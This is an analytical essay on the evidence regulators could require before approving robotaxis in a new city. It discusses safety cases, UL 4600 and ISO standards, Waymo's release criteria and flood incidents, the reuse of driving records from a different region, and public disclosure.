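California requires fresh validation when the operating area changes. A company must drive 25,000 test miles in the intended domain, which will include the new area. However, the company may record San Diego's streets for months, train its model on them and then drive its test miles on the same streets, so the rule does not guarantee testing on places absent from the training data, as a geographic split would.

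That arrangement is reasonable for deciding whether a service may begin, because passengers will ride with software that has already trained on the area. It is weaker when the streets change. A model that has partly memorised a junction, as the planners in the study by Poh and colleagues had, may pass the test and then do worse after roadworks move the kerb. California requires companies to have a process for keeping their maps up to date, but updating a map does not remove the old street layout from a network's parameters.

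## What evidence would justify approval in a new region?

California's rules and the UN regulation both call for a safety case but let the company choose most of the evidence. The authority reviewing it has to judge whether the argument is complete and whether the tests behind it apply to streets in the new region.

### From a broad claim to a test

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "these cars can carry passengers in this city without unreasonable risk". The company divides it into narrower claims until a test can support or refute each one. The claims about rain might be that the car detects heavy rain, that it slows down enough for a wet road, and that it stops somewhere safe when the rain exceeds its limits.

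UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as limited to a particular application in a specified environment, so an argument about Phoenix does not cover London. According to UL, the standard sets no minimum number of test miles and prescribes no type of sensor. The company has to argue that its cars will detect whatever matters within their operational design domain (ODD). The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and UL expects designers to add to its lists of hazards.

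The international standards body ISO has two relevant documents. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers acceptable risk, validation, monitoring and changes during operation, with an annex on AI. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published, which presumably includes most current fleets. ISO marked it for revision within eight months.

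ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes how to derive tests from a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. The company specifies the situations the car could meet, identifies factors that make them dangerous, turns those into concrete scenarios, and runs them. Separate annexes cover dangers from perception, traffic and vehicle control. The standard applies to limited-access highways, so a robotaxi company can use the method but would have to extend it to city streets.

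Both the method and the standards depend on someone identifying the hazard in advance. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry standards focus on specific, identified hazards and keep assumptions from human-supervised driving, whereas a driverless car operates in an open world.

A narrow claim can also fail on its own. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines the claim that an automated truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, and points out that the truck might not recognise that it has to stop in weather it can't tolerate.

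On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A test of flood detection alone could have missed this fault, because the error was in how the car responded to the water.

### Waymo's release criteria

The most detailed public account of a company's own approval process comes from Waymo. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria, four of which bear directly on a new city:

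- Collision avoidance: in simulated conflicts that other road users start, the car's response is compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver.
- Predicted collision risk: Waymo estimates a crash rate from real and simulated collisions and near misses, then compares it with a human rate.
- Road rules: staff identify the rules that apply and turn them into requirements they can test.
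- Impeded progress: Waymo sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieving.

The other eight cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification, vulnerable road users, severe crashes, software bugs, risk management and in-service monitoring. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the same analysis for brand new areas, new vehicles and safety-relevant software updates.

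Specialists report on each criterion to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as leaving denser fog out of the ODD, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in one city than in another. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that both fit the permitted range of rainfall but differ in how much rain they get.

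Waymo's own employees make the launch decision, and the company publishes no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo says single events have blocked deployments in the past, but an outsider can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a launch.

### A dry city, then a wet one

Suppose a company has run robotaxis for years in a dry city with right-hand traffic and applies to run the same cars in a wet city with left-hand traffic. Waymo's planned expansion to London is a similar case.

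The company first has to find out which parts of its safety case no longer hold. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes software that identifies which safety requirements need attention when an ODD changes. Such a tool can only follow links that an engineer has recorded. If nobody recorded that the passenger exit procedure depends on which side the kerb is on, the tool may not flag the procedure when the side changes.

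| Difference | Possible failure | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | The car turns right into the oncoming lane | Planning, and prediction of other vehicles |
| Signs, signals and markings | It mistakes a bus lane for an ordinary lane | Compliance with road rules |
| Rain and spray | It misses a pedestrian, or water covers a lens | Detection, and response to a blocked sensor |
| Wet and flooded roads | It brakes too late or drives into deep water | Stopping distance, and leaving the ODD safely |
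| Local road users | It waits for a gap that never comes | Prediction and progress |
| Kerb on the left | It lets passengers out into traffic | Pick-up and drop-off |
| Remote staff | A worker used to right-hand traffic approves a wrong path | Remote assistance |

Much of the evidence on brakes, computers and cybersecurity carries over to a new region, although years of driving in a dry city provide little evidence that a connector is waterproof.

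The next table lists the evidence that would support each reopened claim. The general mix of simulation, road testing and staged release comes from the standards and Waymo's process. The specific results that would block approval are inferences from the experiments and incidents described so far.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out | Result that should block approval |
|---|---|---|---|
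| Synthetic tests | An unsafe response to a dead camera | Failures in real rain | The car carries on at normal speed with its front camera blacked out |
| Recordings from local streets kept out of training | Frequent planning errors on unfamiliar streets | Errors that build up once the car acts on its plans | Any plan that enters the oncoming lane without good reason |
| Simulator checked against local drives | Failures in known dangerous situations | Hazards nobody modelled | Real wet stops exceed simulated ones by more than the planner's safety margin |
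| Supervised road driving | Common mistakes in real traffic | Rare severe crashes | The safety driver has to prevent a head-on or pedestrian collision |
| Staged release | High rates of stalls and minor crashes | Problems that appear only in a larger fleet or excluded weather | The car meets a stop condition set in advance |

A black frame exactly reproduces the output of a dead camera, so failing this synthetic test should be enough to block approval. A poor result in artificial rain should not block approval by itself, because in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, one kind of training lowered the score on image filters but raised it in real bad weather. Engineers should test on recordings from real wet conditions whether the system does well or badly in artificial rain.

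The authority should choose the test districts for the recordings before training begins, because a planner may memorise streets. Plans that put the car on the wrong side of the road should be counted separately, since the original PDM score doesn't measure driving direction. If the planner makes no such error in 400 right turns, its true error rate is probably below 0.75%, or one turn in 133. A rate just under that limit would still be far too high for a driverless car, so this test can give grounds for rejecting a planner but isn't enough to approve one.

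The simulator has to reproduce how wet roads reduce grip as well as how they look. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and about 25 metres with 0.4, which are plausible values for dry and wet asphalt. A simulator that used the dry value on a wet road would therefore show a car stopping in time for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead when a real car would hit them. Engineers can check the simulator's friction values with braking tests on the city's own roads.

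For supervised driving, counting relevant events is more informative than counting miles. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day and turn right once a mile would make 30,000 right turns in 15 days. If it rains a fifth of the time, they would need 75 days to make 30,000 right turns in the rain. Even a perfect record over 30,000 turns would be consistent with an error rate of one in 10,000, or one error every five days for this fleet. The company would need simulation and a cautious release to address the remaining risk.

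It should also log every takeover for a driving error, even when no component malfunctioned. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes studies in which expert assessors rate human driving to define competent driving. Local driving instructors could rate the robotaxis the same way, which might catch rude or confusing behaviour that never leads to a takeover.

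The first stage might allow 20 cars on roads up to 30 mph, with no driving at night or in heavy rain. The company would then relax one limit at a time, because if it added night driving and heavy rain in the same week, it would struggle to tell which had caused a new problem.

Waymo's flood incidents show why the wording of a stop condition matters. On the day of the April incident, Waymo restricted driving when and where higher-speed roads had an elevated risk of flooding. A month later, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta. The company suspended service in five cities, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*, or six, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

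The restriction may have been too narrow, because it covered only higher-speed roads and the second car was on a city street. A stop condition for the wet city should therefore be an outcome on any road, such as a car entering standing water too deep to cross.

### Proof beforehand or monitoring afterwards?

Koopman told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that overly permissive rules might serve the industry's short-term wishes but not the public, because companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety. Recalls also work only if someone investigates crashes, and the European Transport Safety Council warns in *Europe’s robotaxi expansion risks lack of safety oversight* (2026) that commercial launches are outpacing the capacity to do so.

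The other side's practical objection is that statistical proof takes too many miles. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper that calculates the mileage needed. He concludes from it that regulators will need measures other than direct comparison with human drivers. A company also cannot find every hazard before launch. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that developers may overlook some, and that the mix of hazards may shift over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. It gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency stop manoeuvre in the fleet.

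Few people defend either extreme. Favarò and colleagues, for instance, describe making predictions before launch and later confirming them with data from the road. People still disagree about how much a company has to know on the first day. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, suggests asking whether a problem was foreseeable. He cites a Waymo that couldn't handle a road closed by a grass fire in California, although UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since 2020. By that test, the company in the example should prove before launch that its vehicles can handle floods and left-hand traffic.

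It seems right to require evidence before approval for foreseeable failures that could kill someone, and to rely on monitoring and recall for most others. Monitoring is a reasonable way to discover that cars block a bus stop, but if they fail to detect pedestrians through road spray, someone may be injured before monitoring reveals the problem.

A first stage without problems isn't enough evidence for approval, because Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn some former oddities into real problems. If each car drives 100 miles a day, an event that happens once per million miles would occur about every 500 days in a fleet of 20 cars and every five days in a fleet of 2,000.

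### Should the dry city's record count?

Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update, equipment change or new area can make past data less predictive. But discarding all of that data would be wasteful, since the same car has shown that it can follow a lane and stop for traffic.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to give a car's driving record from an old setting partial credit in a new one. The assessor states how likely the car is to be safe enough in each setting, and how likely the new setting is to be no worse than the old. The method then finds the most pessimistic beliefs that fit those statements and updates them with the driving record.

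Their example moves an unchanged car from winter to summer in the same city, with 90% confidence that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios already in hand, the winter record raises confidence in the car from 84.4% to 89.9%. (These minimums look slightly too high. An assessor who gives an 80% chance to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance to one just above 1 in 1,000 meets the stated conditions, but reaches only 82.7% after 200 clean summer scenarios.)

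A simplified version shows how much depends on the "no worse" judgement. In it, an assessor is 80% sure that the car is safe enough in each city. The table divides 100 chances as pessimistically as possible, first for an assessor who is 90% sure that the new city is no worse, then for one who is 80% sure.

| Old city | New city | 90% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 70 | 60 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 10 | 20 |
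| Safe | Unsafe | 10 | 20 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 10 | 0 |

A very long clean record in the old city rules out the two rows in which the car is unsafe there. For the assessor who was 90% sure, this leaves 70 chances that the car is safe in the new city and 10 that it is not, so confidence in its safety there rises from 80% to 87.5%. For the other assessor, it leaves 60 and 20, so confidence falls to 75%. In this simplified case, the old record raises confidence only if the assessor is more than 84% sure that the new city is no worse.

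A safety record from dry roads with right-hand traffic should not count toward the overall safety claim for a city with wet roads and left-hand traffic, because nobody could reasonably be sure enough that the new city is no worse. The record could still support narrower claims for which the new city is plausibly no worse, such as the reliability of the computers.

### Training to the test

A fixed list of test scenarios would make applications easier to compare, but if the list were published, developers could train their systems on its junctions, just as they can on a fixed set of image filters.

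The authority could announce which skill it will test but keep the test scenes secret. Companies would know that the test includes right turns across traffic in the rain, but not which junctions or gaps in traffic it uses. ISO 34502 already has an annex on constrained random testing, which generates scenarios within set limits to look for unknown dangers.

Companies might object that they can't contest a failure they aren't allowed to examine. The authority could release failed scenes after the decision and replace them before the next test. It would then have to keep recording new streets, and a small city would have the most trouble affording this. The proposal to keep scenes secret is an inference from the benchmark research, and no regulator's experience is available to show how well it works.

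### Does delay cost more than it saves?

If robotaxis crash less often than people, some preventable crashes will happen during every month of testing. Suppose human drivers in the wet city have three injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxis would have 82% fewer, as Waymo reports for its five areas. If every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one, a six-month delay would lead to about one extra injury crash for a fleet of 20 cars and about 45 for a fleet of 1,000.

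The 82% figure might not hold in the new region. If the car had an undetected fault and caused ten injury crashes per million miles, six months with 20 cars would add between two and three injury crashes. On these numbers, launching early would do more harm than good on average if the chance of such a fault exceeds about one in four. Local testing should reduce that chance most in its early weeks, when it finds the common errors. The case for delay is therefore strongest before the first small launch. A regulator that adds months of paperwork to each later expansion should have to explain what it expects to learn.

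Koopman proposes several minimum requirements and says a car must meet all of them. They include a crash record no worse than that of comparable human-driven cars, no substantial shift of risk onto any group of road users, and obedience to road rules except where a deviation is justified. A service that protects its passengers but hits more pedestrians would fail, even if total injuries fell.

One reader of Koopman's article on scaling objected that Koopman counts every robotaxi mishap but treats the human drivers that robotaxis replace as neutral, although people also cause plenty of disruption that never appears in death statistics. That is a fair objection to raw lists of incidents. Regulators could address it by comparing rates, such as blocked junctions per million miles, but few cities measure how often human drivers block junctions.

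### What should companies disclose?

An independent assessment can leave the safety case private. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report gives the degree of conformity with the standard, not the contents of the safety case. Companies can argue that full publication would expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and few members of the public could evaluate thousands of pages.

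Koopman wants companies to acknowledge disruption, publish a specific and measurable plan, and show that the fix worked. He argues that without such evidence, the public has only the company's word.

These demands are compatible if the regulator sees the full case and the public sees a standard set of results. For the wet city, an inference from the evidence is that the public set should include:

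- the miles driven and the number of right turns, wet and dry, for each software version
- every blocking result, with what the company changed and how it retested
- collisions, strandings and wrong-side events after launch
- the number of requests to remote staff per thousand miles

The authority needs the figure for remote assistance requests because crash rates don't show how often the cars relied on remote help. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that the industry needs to take the effectiveness of remote assistance seriously. If requests rose sharply after the move to the wet city, the authority would have grounds to hold the fleet at 20 cars until the company explained why.
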